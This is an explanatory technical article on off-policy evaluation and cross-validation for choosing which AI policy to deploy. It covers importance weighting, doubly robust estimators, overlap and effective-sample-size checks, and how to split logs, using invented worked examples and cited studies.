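# Off-policy cross-validation for choosing which AI policy to deploy

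## What is being chosen, and what a log of past interactions records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data that a different rule collected. Developers of recommendation and advertising systems use it because the obvious alternative, an A/B test, exposes real users to an untried system and needs new traffic for every version tested. Off-policy cross-validation adds data splitting, as in ordinary machine learning. A developer fits models on one part of a log and scores candidates on another. "Candidates" can mean new versions of the AI system or the statistical tools that judge those versions, and failing to distinguish the two causes much confusion.

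Reusing one log to score many decision rules can greatly reduce the traffic needed. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe a Microsoft service that does this, and they estimate that it can evaluate a billion rules with the data that 21 A/B tests would need. This estimate requires the running system to have tried every action with some minimum probability, which the baseline systems in their own content-recommendation deployments did not do.

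### One row per interaction

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. The action might be a news story, a response, a prompt template or a choice of model. The logging policy is the one that was running while the log accumulated, and a candidate policy is one that the developer is considering for release and has not deployed. Each interaction leaves a row with four fields,

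$$(x_i,\; a_i,\; p_i,\; r_i).$$

The context $x_i$ is the information available to the policy when it acted, and $a_i$ is the action it took. The propensity $p_i$ is the probability with which the logging policy chose that action in that context. The reward $r_i$ scores the outcome, for example 1 if the user approved and 0 if not. Because each row records its own propensity, the log remains usable even if the logging policy changes during collection. Rewards often arrive late and are recorded separately from the actions. The service that Agarwal and colleagues built therefore holds every row for the same delay before using it, because otherwise quick clicks on clickbait would enter the data ahead of slower rewards.

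Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published a real log of this kind, from the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. For seven days in November 2019, the site randomly assigned each page view to one of two policies. One recommended items uniformly at random, and the other used a learning algorithm called Bernoulli Thompson sampling. In the campaign that covered all items, the random policy produced about 1.4 million rows with a click rate of 0.35%, and the learning algorithm about 12.2 million with a click rate of 0.50%. Each row includes the probability of showing the item, which the team computed afterwards by simulating the algorithm with its stored parameters.

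No row contains the reward for an action the policy did not take. In ordinary supervised learning, a photograph's label ("dog") is enough to mark any guess right or wrong, whereas a click on a sports story doesn't show whether the same visitor would have clicked on a politics story. The same gap exists in the logs of language-model routers, which are programs that decide which of several models should answer a prompt. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router whose reward combines response quality, generation cost and operational penalties. After deployment, that reward is available only for the model the router called. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most routers nonetheless train on data that include a score for every model on every prompt.

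### Policy value, with an invented example

The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if deployed. Writing $q(x,a)$ for the mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\, q(x,a)\Big].$$

Suppose an assistant has three ways to answer, and users either approve of the answer or don't. The numbers below are invented, and the probabilities and approval rates are the same in every context to keep the arithmetic short.

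| | Logging policy | Candidate A | Candidate B | True approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Way 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Way 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| True value | 0.609 | 0.622 | 0.652 | |

Candidate B's value is $0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.10 \times 0.64 + 0.80 \times 0.66 = 0.652$. B is the best of the three policies, but a developer who has only the log cannot see the last column or the last row. The log's average reward directly estimates the logging policy's value of 0.609. For A and B, the developer has to estimate the value from choices made by a different policy.

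### Three basic estimators

Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, reweights the rewards. Each row gets an importance weight, the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}.$$

In one example row, the assistant answered in way 3 and the user approved. The row's propensity is 0.05. Candidate B would have chosen way 3 with probability 0.80, so the weight is $0.80/0.05 = 16$ and the row contributes $16 \times 1 = 16$ to B's sum. Candidate A would have chosen way 3 with probability 0.10, so the same row contributes $0.10/0.05 = 2$ to A's sum. If the user had disapproved, the row would have contributed 0 to both sums.

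A single row can contribute 16 to the average, even though an approval rate cannot exceed 1, because way 3 turns up in only one row in twenty and B would use it sixteen times as often. Over many rows, each action appears with frequency $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ and carries weight $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so the logging policy's probabilities cancel and the action enters the average in the candidate's proportion. For B that gives $0.80 \times 0.125 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.667 \times 0.64 + 0.05 \times 16 \times 0.66$, which is 0.652 again. IPS is therefore unbiased when the propensities are right and the log covers the candidate's actions, but its variance is high when some weights are large, as they are for B.

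The direct method does without weights. The developer fits a reward model $\hat q(x,a)$, a function that predicts the reward of an action in a context, and averages its predictions over what the candidate would do:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

("Reward model" is also the name of a different model, the one that scores a language model's outputs during training.) The direct method usually has low variance because it never divides by a small probability, but errors in the reward model carry over into its estimates. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) notes that the resulting bias need not shrink as the log grows, since a linear model of a strongly curved relation stays wrong however much data it is fitted to. In the invented example, a crude model that predicts 0.60 for everything is exactly right about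 way 1, which makes up 80% of the log, but it is useless for choosing between A and B because it gives both a value of 0.60.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and corrects them with reweighted residuals:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

With the crude model, a way-3 row now contributes $0.60 + 16 \times (1 - 0.60) = 7.0$ to B's sum if it earned approval and $0.60 - 16 \times 0.60 = -9.0$ if it earned disapproval. The expected average over all rows is 0.652, so the correction makes up for the model's failure to distinguish the candidates. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the estimator is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is accurate, provided that the reward model comes from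 separate data. Its variance is usually lower than that of IPS when the predictions are good. Saito and colleagues warn that the doubly robust estimator can have a larger error than IPS when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that its family does not contain the true relation.

All of this works best when there are few possible actions. In principle, a language model is a policy with prompts as contexts and whole responses as actions, but the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a candidate model makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more probable than the logging model did, the weight for that response is about 145. Often the probabilities are unavailable because the model is accessed through a commercial interface. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) give both problems as reasons to match responses by similarity of meaning instead of using probability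 ratios for full responses.

The other solution is to define the action more coarsely. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) kept the language model fixed and defined each action only by which tool the coach called, if any, and whether it answered concisely or in detail. This leaves eight possible actions per turn.

### What the estimates assume

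IPS and the doubly robust estimator first require overlap, a condition their formulas do not show: wherever the candidate would take an action with positive probability, the logging policy must also have had a positive probability of taking it. If the assistant had never used way 3, the log would determine only $0.06 + 0.064 = 0.124$ of B's value, and the rest could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80. A reward model would still produce an estimate for way 3, but no row in the log could confirm it. Agarwal and Kakade state the general limit: if the candidate and logging policy systematically disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contexts, a bias of order $\varepsilon$ is in general unavoidable. A system that always takes the same action in a given context has no overlap with any policy that would act differently there. Even when overlap holds, the log may contain very few useful rows, so developers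 run diagnostics on the weights before trusting a score.

The recorded propensities must also be correct. Suppose the assistant used way 3 in 10% of rounds, and way 1 correspondingly less often, while the log still recorded the old probabilities. IPS would then converge to an approval rate of about 1.18 for B, so more data would not correct the error. Such errors have ordinary causes. Editors at MSN, one of the sites Agarwal and colleagues worked with, sometimes overrode the algorithm by locking a story in place, and typical systems record only the override.

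Some logs don't include propensities. *Beyond IPS* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate the weights for a multi-stage advertising system whose true propensities are unavailable. Ozolcer and Bae also reconstructed propensities from their log. Their model of the coach's tool choices had an expected calibration error of 0.157, meaning that its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size would be about three times as large as a true propensity of 0.05.

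A subtler requirement is that the logged context include everything that influences both the action and the reward. This holds by design when the system draws its action at random using only what the log records, but it usually fails when users choose the model themselves. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries generously. The model's average rating in the log therefore mixes its quality with the tastes of the people who chose it, and a larger log only makes the estimate of that mixture more precise. The paper proposes combining a small experiment that randomizes model choice with replays of the models on stored contexts. Under its assumptions, these two sources are enough to recover each model's value, and the large log only reduces the estimation error.

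The standard setup also treats rows as independent draws. Ozolcer and Bae had 280 rated turns from only seven people, and turns from one conversation share a user, a topic and a mood. This dependence need not bias the average, but error bars computed as if there were 280 separate users can be far too narrow, so they resampled whole sessions to compute their intervals.

Finally, the contexts must not depend on the policy. Dudík and colleagues contrast their setting with medicine, where a treatment changes the patient's condition at the next visit. AI assistants can be closer to the medical case. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) survey language-model agents that offer help unprompted. They observe that interventions usually change later states, so a session cannot be treated as a set of independent samples. Ozolcer and Bae therefore present their results as turn-by-turn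 comparisons and do not claim to estimate the long-run value of a coaching policy. Even when single interactions are self-contained, the estimates predict future performance only if the environment stays the same. It may change because of breaking news or because the newly deployed policy changes what users do.

### Cross-validation and three different choices

Cross-validation is the standard way to judge a predictive model on data it has not seen. As Arlot and Celisse (2009) describe in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, the analyst splits the data, trains each candidate on one part and estimates its error on the other, so that a model is not rewarded for memorizing its training set. $K$-fold cross-validation divides the data at random into $K$ equal parts, fits the model $K$ times with a different part left out each time, and averages the errors on the left-out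 parts. This average describes the fitting procedure more than any particular fitted model. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove that, for ordinary linear regression, it estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples of the same size better than it estimates the error of the one model in hand.

Cross-validation is harder with logs than in supervised learning, where each held-out example comes with its label and the analyst can compute the error directly. A held-out row of a log contains the reward for only one action, and no row contains the value of a policy. The score is therefore an estimate, and what it should estimate depends on what the developer is choosing.

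A developer deciding whether to release A or B is choosing between policies. Each has a true value, 0.622 or 0.652 in the example, and the developer wants the policy with the highest. The developer faces the same choice when a training procedure has many settings and each setting produces a policy. Picking the setting with the highest estimated value is risky, because Saito and Nomura (2024) found in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* that the search can end at settings whose performance the estimator greatly overstates.

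Choosing among reward models is a different task because the candidates are predictors, such as a linear regression and a neural network that each forecast approval. The developer wants the one with the smallest prediction error on the actions that matter for the decision. Plain held-out error on the log doesn't measure this, since 80% of the rows come from way 1 and a model can do well on them while being badly wrong about way 3. The developer only needs to rank the models correctly, which is easier than estimating the exact size of each model's error. *Counterfactual Cross-Validation* (Saito and Yasui, 2020) bases its method on this observation for the closely related problem of predicting treatment effects.

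The developer may instead have settled on one policy and be unsure which estimate of its value to believe. For example, IPS might return 0.71 for candidate B and the direct method 0.60, when B's true value is 0.652. The better estimator is the one that tends to be closer to the true value, whether its estimate is high or low. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) apply cross-validation to this task in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*. They distinguish it from selecting a policy because their method relies on all the candidate estimators having the same target. A developer who kept the highest estimate, as when choosing between policies, would report 0.71 for B only because IPS happened to err upwards.

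## Checking whether the log can support the comparison

Importance weights depend only on the logging and candidate policies and the logged actions, so a developer can compute them and rule out some candidates before looking at any rewards. The order of the checks matters because some later checks can give acceptable results even when an earlier one has failed.

### Recorded or reconstructed propensities

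Ideally, the system records each action's probability when it draws the action. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft support bot in which hand-written rules often overrode the model's choice. Logging the final action was not enough, because its probability was hard to work out. The team rebuilt the bot so that the policy chooses only among actions that the business rules allow.

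Recorded propensities can also be wrong. The bot seeded its random draws with the user's ID and query, so that a user who repeated a question would get the same answer. At one point the ID started arriving empty in a large share of the data. Users without an ID who typed the same query then all got the same draw. The recorded propensities no longer matched how the bot randomized its choices, and the offline results were wrong.

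The quality of reconstructed propensities can vary within one log. Ozolcer and Bae's model of tool choice was poorly calibrated, but their error for the choice between concise and detailed answers was only 0.050.

A good test of reconstructed propensities is to treat the logging policy as a candidate, which should make every weight 1. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran this test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* on about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. They reconstructed each propensity by feeding the saved response back through the model that was supposed to have written it and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens. For a second copy of the same model with the same prompt, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted rounds that would be about as informative) was 26% of the log instead of 100%. They suspect that tokenization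 mismatches and nondeterminism in the commercial interface caused the drop.

### The average weight

If the propensities are right and overlap holds, the expected weight is $\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} = 1$. The average weight over the log should therefore be close to 1, with a standard error of $\sqrt{(\overline{w^2}-1)/n}$, where $\overline{w^2}$ is the mean squared weight. In the invented example from the previous section, with 2,000 rounds, the standard error is 0.017 for candidate A and 0.077 for candidate B. An average of 0.90 would be unremarkable for B, at about 1.3 standard errors below 1, but for A it would be about 6 standard errors below, a clear sign that the propensities are wrong or overlap fails.

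In the earlier case, the assistant used way 3 in 10% of rounds but the log recorded 5%. B's average weight would be about 1.79 and A's 1.07, both too far from 1 to be due to chance.

An average well below 1 usually means that actions are missing. If the assistant had never used way 3, B's average weight would be 0.20, and the shortfall of 0.80 would be the share of B's behavior that we cannot evaluate from the log. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) gives the resulting bias of IPS as the candidate's probability of each missing action times that action's mean reward, summed over the missing actions and averaged over contexts. For B this is $0.80 \times 0.66 = 0.528$.

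The weights can average 1 overall because errors in different groups cancel, for example if the average is 1.2 for new users and 0.8 for returning ones. The expected weight is 1 in every context, so the check is worth repeating within groups of users and types of request.

### The largest weight and the effective sample size

The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\overline{w^2}},$$

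where the approximation holds when the average weight is close to 1. For B the mean squared weight is $0.80 \times 0.125^2 + 0.15 \times 0.667^2 + 0.05 \times 16^2 = 12.9$, nearly all of it from way 3.

| 2,000 rounds | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Share of log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2.67 | 1.58 | about 1,270 | 63% |
| Candidate B | 16 | 12.9 | about 155 | 8% |

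*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) explains what the number means for self-normalized IPS, which divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Here, the self-normalized estimate for B is about as good as one from 155 rounds of running B itself. With an approval rate near 0.65, 155 rounds give a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the true gap of 0.03 between A and B.

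Real logs can be much better or far worse. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) used data from Drink Less, a trial that fixed its randomization probabilities in advance. The largest weight was 2.375, and the chosen policy kept 58.9% of the decision points. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a learned treatment policy on a registry of stroke patients. The effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, and the largest weight, a product over successive decisions, was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$.

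The stroke study cites 10% of the log as a common minimum, which A meets and B does not. But the percentage is a crude guide, since 8% of two million rounds would be more than enough to tell A from B. It matters more whether the absolute number is large enough for the difference the developer wants to detect.

Both numbers can be misleading when the log is missing actions that a candidate would take. If the assistant had never used way 3, the first formula above would give B an effective sample size of about 1,020, over six times the figure in the table, because the rows with large weights would be missing. The largest observed weight can also be too low. Suppose a candidate gives probability 0.10 to an action that the logging policy takes once in 10,000 rounds. The weight for that action is 1,000, but a log of 2,000 rows has an 82% chance of not containing it. The developer should therefore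 also compute the largest possible weight from the two policies' probabilities.

Some logs that include exploration still cannot support the comparison. Under the common epsilon-greedy scheme, a system takes its preferred action most of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise. Karampatziakis and colleagues give the example of 20 actions with 10% exploration. Each non-preferred action then has a propensity of 0.005, so if a candidate chooses such an action with probability 1, each match gets a weight of 200. For a candidate that agrees with the preferred action half the time and otherwise acts randomly, they put the effective sample size at 1% of the log.

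### Missing ratings

The weights correct for which action the system took, but not for missing user ratings. The support bot asks whether its answer solved the problem, and users can reply yes, reply no or ignore the question. Dropping the rows without a reply means estimating approval only among users who reply, while counting them as zeros changes the reward to "answered and approved". A difference in the share of users who reply, either between actions or between kinds of user, is a warning sign.

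If the difference depends only on things in the log, the developer can divide each rated row's weight by the estimated probability of a rating. Ozolcer and Bae, whose users rated 80% of turns, did this. The corrected scores can have much smaller effective sample sizes. Suppose that half of the assistant's users are regulars who rate 40% of answers and half are newcomers who rate 10%. A newcomer's rating of a way-3 answer then has a weight of $16/0.10 = 160$ in B's score. B's effective sample size falls from 155 to about 25, and A's from 1,270 to about 200.

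No such correction works if people's opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it. Suppose users who liked a way-3 answer rate it half the time and users who disliked it rate it a quarter of the time. Its approval rate among rated answers would be 0.80 instead of 0.66, and the developer couldn't detect the error from the log. The developer could follow up with a random sample of the silent users, or use an outcome that is available for every user. For example, the support bot's team also monitors requests for a human agent, which a user can make at any time.

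### What to do with a candidate that fails

Dropping the candidate is often right, especially if it relies on an action that the log doesn't contain. One alternative is to combine logs from several domains, such as countries where a new feature is already running, as Natsubori and colleagues do. Their method can be unbiased even if the target domain's log doesn't contain the action, as long as a similar domain's log does and the fitted reward model captures how the domains differ.

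A developer can also mix the candidate with the logging policy. A policy that follows B half the time and the logging policy otherwise has a largest weight of 8.5 and an effective sample size of about 504. Its true value is 0.6305, still higher than A's 0.622. But its IPS score is the average of the logging policy's score and B's, so it adds no information about B. Releasing this policy would be a smaller change than releasing B. If the mixture ran for the next 2,000 rounds, B's effective sample size on the new log would be about 1,240.

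The developer can also apply this idea during training, by penalizing a new policy for moving away from the logging policy. Karampatziakis and colleagues report that this could increase the effective sample size fivefold without much effect on the mean reward. To evaluate B itself, though, the developer would have to collect new data.

### What counts as an action in a language-model log

All of these checks depend on what the developer counts as an action, and a language model allows several choices. If each token is an action, the individual weights stay near 1. But each token becomes part of the context for the next, and the user reacts to the whole response, so scoring a new model still requires multiplying the weights together, as in the earlier 500-token example. The same products arise in training. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), training systems often cap the weights, which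 introduces bias.

When each action is a whole response, the weights are usually unusable. Landesberg and Narayan used a log from Llama 3.3 70B to evaluate three candidates: a larger model, the same Llama model with a different system prompt, and a deliberately unhelpful version. For each candidate, the effective sample size was less than 1% of the log. Smoothing the weights raised it to more than 80%, but the resulting IPS scores put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing evened out the weights but did not add the missing responses, and only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were of a kind that these candidates would typically write. Landesberg and Narayan also found that the major closed providers did not offer a way to compute the probability of a supplied response, which the weights require.

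One recommendation is to have the candidate write new responses and to score them with a cheap judge model calibrated on a small set of trusted labels. In an experiment, this method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts users' reactions.

Decoding settings can remove overlap completely. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable token, so in principle one response has propensity 1 and every other response has propensity 0. No weight can exceed 1, so the log would pass a check on the largest weight. But the average weight is the candidate's probability of writing exactly the same text, which is close to 0 for a long response. Low temperatures cause nearly as much trouble. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02 at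 temperature 0.1. The log must record the probabilities after the temperature adjustment, because the system used those.

It is much easier to treat the choice of prompt template, tool or model as the action and the generated text as part of the outcome. The text's probability then cancels from the weight because, for a given choice, the same model writes the text under either policy. This cancellation fails if the provider updates the underlying model after the log was collected. If a small decision head (the component that makes the choice) has eight options and always gives each a probability of at least 0.05, no weight can exceed 20. A log of routing decisions also cannot be used to evaluate a new model that the router has never called.

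### Sets of responses and similar sentences

When the action space has to stay large, some methods pool actions that ought to earn similar rewards. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, do this for rankings. The logging policy draws an ordered list of $K$ responses from a pool of $L$, and a person reorders them by preference. A policy's value is the probability that its first response is the person's favorite. Ordinary IPS needs the probability of the exact ordered list. If the person's preference depends only on which responses are in the list, the estimator can use the unordered set $S$ and average this quantity over the rows:

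$$\frac{P_{\pi}(S\mid x)}{P_{\pi_0}(S\mid x)}\;\pi(a^*\mid S,x).$$

Here $P_{\pi}$ and $P_{\pi_0}$ are the probabilities that the candidate and the logging policy produce the set $S$, and $\pi(a^*\mid S,x)$ is the candidate's probability of putting the favorite $a^*$ first. With $K=L=7$, every weight is 1 because the seven responses have 5,040 possible orders but form only one set.

Bhargava and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses written by popular language models. The logging probabilities came from Phi3, and the candidates were mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3. The set-based estimator had the lowest error for lists of more than two responses, and ordinary IPS had the highest error for every list length. With pairs, the direct method did well because the best two responses were so evenly matched that a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly right.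 They also rescaled each model's probabilities to sum to 1 over the seven responses, which avoids the problem of open-ended text. The set-based weights would be wrong if people favored whichever response they saw first.

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, pool by meaning instead. Their policy chooses a prompt for a frozen language model, and the user reacts to the sentence it writes. Two prompts may well lead to similar sentences, so the method compares how often each policy produces something close to the logged sentence $s$:

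$$\tilde w(s,x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[K_\tau(s,s')]}{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[K_\tau(s,s')]}.$$

The kernel $K_\tau$ is a similarity score that falls as two sentences get further apart, and the bandwidth $\tau$ sets how quickly it falls. A wide bandwidth makes the weights more even but adds bias by pooling sentences that users would rate differently. A narrow one reduces this bias but increases the variance. The kernel also makes overlap easier to satisfy, because the logging policy only has to be able to produce similar sentences, even if it never used the same prompt.

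Kiyohara and colleagues use these weights to train policies, so their results are only indirect evidence about scoring them. In a synthetic test with 1,000 prompts, their method learned a better policy from 500 rows than the alternatives did from 8,000. They also tested it on personalized movie descriptions, with 1,000 candidate prompts and 50,000 logged rows. Averaged over 25 runs, their method improved on using no prompt by about five times as much as the other methods did. The rewards came from a simulator trained on MovieLens ratings, not from real users reading the descriptions.

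To score a whole model, Xiang and colleagues reweight human-labeled responses from an old model to resemble unlabeled responses from a new one. On Chatbot Arena data, their estimate of GPT-4's win rate had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.088 for a doubly robust estimator with classifier-based weights. The approach assumes that the judge models make similar errors on responses with similar embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). It can also need a lot of labels, because in their analysis one part of the error shrinks as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the embedded responses vary. If $d_0$ were 10, halving that part would take about 1,000 times as many labels.

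## Splitting the log and scoring each candidate on held-out data

A developer who trains policies and scores them on the same rows will get misleading scores, even from a log that passes these checks. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) tried this with a simulated hopping robot in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*. They trained 36 policies with different settings and picked those with the highest predicted value on their own training data. On the log they considered most realistic, the chosen policy earned 328 points, while the best available policy earned 3,658.

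### Three parts of the log

Below, a recipe means a training procedure, with all its settings fixed, that turns a set of rows into a policy. A developer can compare recipes as follows.

1. Reserve a test part before fitting anything, and compute no scores on it until the end.
2. Divide the remaining rows into a training part and a scoring part, and train one policy with each recipe on the training part.
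3. Estimate each policy's value on the scoring part, using the same rows and the same estimator for all of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other divisions, either rotating through $K$ folds or drawing new random splits, and average each recipe's scores.
5. Retrain the winning recipe on everything outside the test part, and score the resulting policy once on the test part.

The size of the test part should depend on the weights, not on a customary percentage. In the example with 2,000 rounds, a fifth of the log is 400 rows, of which about 20 show way 3. For candidate B, those 400 rows are equivalent to about 31 equally weighted rows, so the standard error is about 0.09. Reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 29,000 rows in the test part alone. With a log this small, it may be better to use all the rows for selection and get the final estimate from a live trial.

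The practice of weighting held-out rows comes from supervised learning. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, considered models whose future inputs are distributed differently from the training inputs. They multiply each held-out loss $\ell$ by the ratio of the two densities:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x_j)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_j)}\;\ell\big(x_j, y_j, \hat f^{(-j)}(x_j)\big),$$

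where $\hat f^{(-j)}$ is the model fitted without row $j$. The expected value of this score is exactly the expected error, on future inputs, of a model trained on $n-1$ rows. In a toy regression whose future inputs lay at the edge of the training range, choosing a setting by this score gave a mean error of 0.077. Unweighted cross-validation gave 0.356, and the best possible choice 0.069.

In a log, the input is the context and the action, and the ratio becomes the importance weight. Muandet, Kanagawa and colleagues (2018) adapt the idea in *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* to choose the settings of a model that predicts a policy's value. They reweight the rewards in each held-out fold and choose the settings whose predictions are closest to the reweighted result.

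### Cross-fitting the reward model

The doubly robust estimator contains a fitted reward model, so it needs a split of its own even if the candidate policy involves no training. Suppose that no context repeats and that the reward model memorizes its training rows, predicting 0.60 for everything else. On those training rows every residual is zero, and the correction that makes the estimator robust disappears. Each row then contributes

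$$\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,r_i + \big(1-\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\big)\times 0.60,$$

which averages 0.603 for candidate A and 0.603 for candidate B. Their true values are 0.622 and 0.652, and a longer log would not bring the scores any closer. On new rows it behaves like the crude model in the earlier example, and B's expected score is 0.652 again.

Cross-fitting gives every row a score from a model that has not seen it. The developer divides the rows into $K$ folds, fits a reward model $\hat q^{(-k)}$ on all folds except fold $k$, and uses it to score fold $k$. The final estimate, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) writes it, is the average

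$$\hat V_{\text{CF}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \hat V_{\text{DR}}\big(\pi;\, D_k,\, \hat q^{(-k)}\big),$$

where $D_k$ is the data in fold $k$. Each fold's reward model thus comes from separate data, as the estimator's unbiasedness requires. A developer who has to estimate the propensities should fit that model on the other folds too, as *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (2020) does.

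Memorization is an extreme case, but Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction*, show that a single training step can be enough to cause the problem. In their example the reward is always $c$ and the candidate is the logging policy itself, so the true value is $c$. They take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a small network for each of $K$ actions, and let the log grow with $\phi$ rows per context feature. The doubly robust score on the training rows then converges to

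$$c - \frac{\eta\, c\,(K-1)}{\phi}.$$

With three actions, a step size of 0.1 and two rows per feature, the score is 10% too low because each row's reward pulls the prediction for that row toward itself, which makes the residual too small. This effect fades only if the number of rows grows faster than the number of features.

Jain and colleagues also propose an alternative to cross-fitting that estimates each row's influence on its own prediction and removes it. In a simulation with 4,096 rows and 2,048 features, this reduced the bias from 0.0149 to 0.0006. The method had about the same overall error as ten-fold cross-fitting (0.0183 against 0.0185) and ran much faster. But the proof requires normally distributed contexts and a logging policy that ignores the context, so cross-fitting is the safer default for most logs.

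### Scoring a recipe or a frozen policy

A frozen policy is one that will not change before release, such as a hand-written prompt template, a purchased model or a particular trained checkpoint. It can be scored on any row not used to train it, and only the reward model requires folds. Cross-validating a training recipe evaluates the recipe rather than a single policy, because every fold produces a new policy. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) makes this distinction for rules that assign treatments to people, using a plain split into training and test data to evaluate one fixed rule and cross-validation to evaluate the learning algorithm.

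Suppose a recipe produces candidate B from four out of five training sets, and candidate A from the fifth, where the few way-3 rows happen to have poor rewards. Cross-validation estimates the average value, $0.8 \times 0.652 + 0.2 \times 0.622 = 0.646$, but no policy the developer could ship has that value. A high score also doesn't suggest that the final policy is one of the better ones the recipe could have produced. For ordinary linear regression with normal noise, Bates and colleagues prove that, given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the data.

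The recipe's average is the right quantity for choosing training settings, or for a system that retrains every week, since each week's policy is a new draw. To decide whether to release one particular policy, the developer needs that policy's own value, so step 5 above scores the retrained policy on the test part.

A recipe's score also comes from policies trained on fewer rows than the final one. This often makes little difference. In a toy example with 90 rows, *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports an average cross-validated error of 0.859 for models trained on 80 rows and a true average error of 0.851 for models trained on all 90. That gap was negligible compared with the noise in the estimate.

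With many features, however, the best setting for a smaller training set may not be the best for the full one. Jain and colleagues tested this by choosing when to stop training a reward model. In the simulation with 4,096 rows, ten-fold cross-validation led to a prediction error 0.0082 above the best achievable, compared with 0.0025 for their criterion, which uses the full training set. Stopping according to the error on the training rows led to a prediction error about 0.59 above the best, so training on fewer rows added far less error than scoring on the training rows did.

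### Why a single split misleads

Offline reinforcement learning uses existing logs to train policies that make sequences of decisions. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that logged data can rank such policies reliably if the developer chooses the training algorithm and the value estimator carefully. Nie and colleagues later studied the effect of the split when data are scarce.

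They prove with a constructed example that one split can fail. Each episode consists of six choices between two actions, and the logging policy chooses at random. Only one of the 64 possible sequences earns a large reward, so a log of 200 episodes contains about three that do. A recipe that plans over all six steps can learn the sequence from one such episode, while recipes that plan over fewer steps produce policies that take a small immediate reward instead.

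A random split of the log into halves puts all three good episodes in the same half with probability 24.6%. If that is the scoring half, the full-length recipe has no example to learn from. If it is the training half, the recipe learns the route, but no episode in the scoring half shows that the route leads to a high reward. The developer picks an inferior recipe in both cases. An 80/20 split raises the probability to 52%.

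Averaging over several random splits solves this. When both halves of a split contain a good episode, the full-length recipe scores more than twice as high as its rivals, so it has the highest average score if at least half of the splits are like this. With five splits, that happens at least 90% of the time, and the probability approaches 1 as splits are added.

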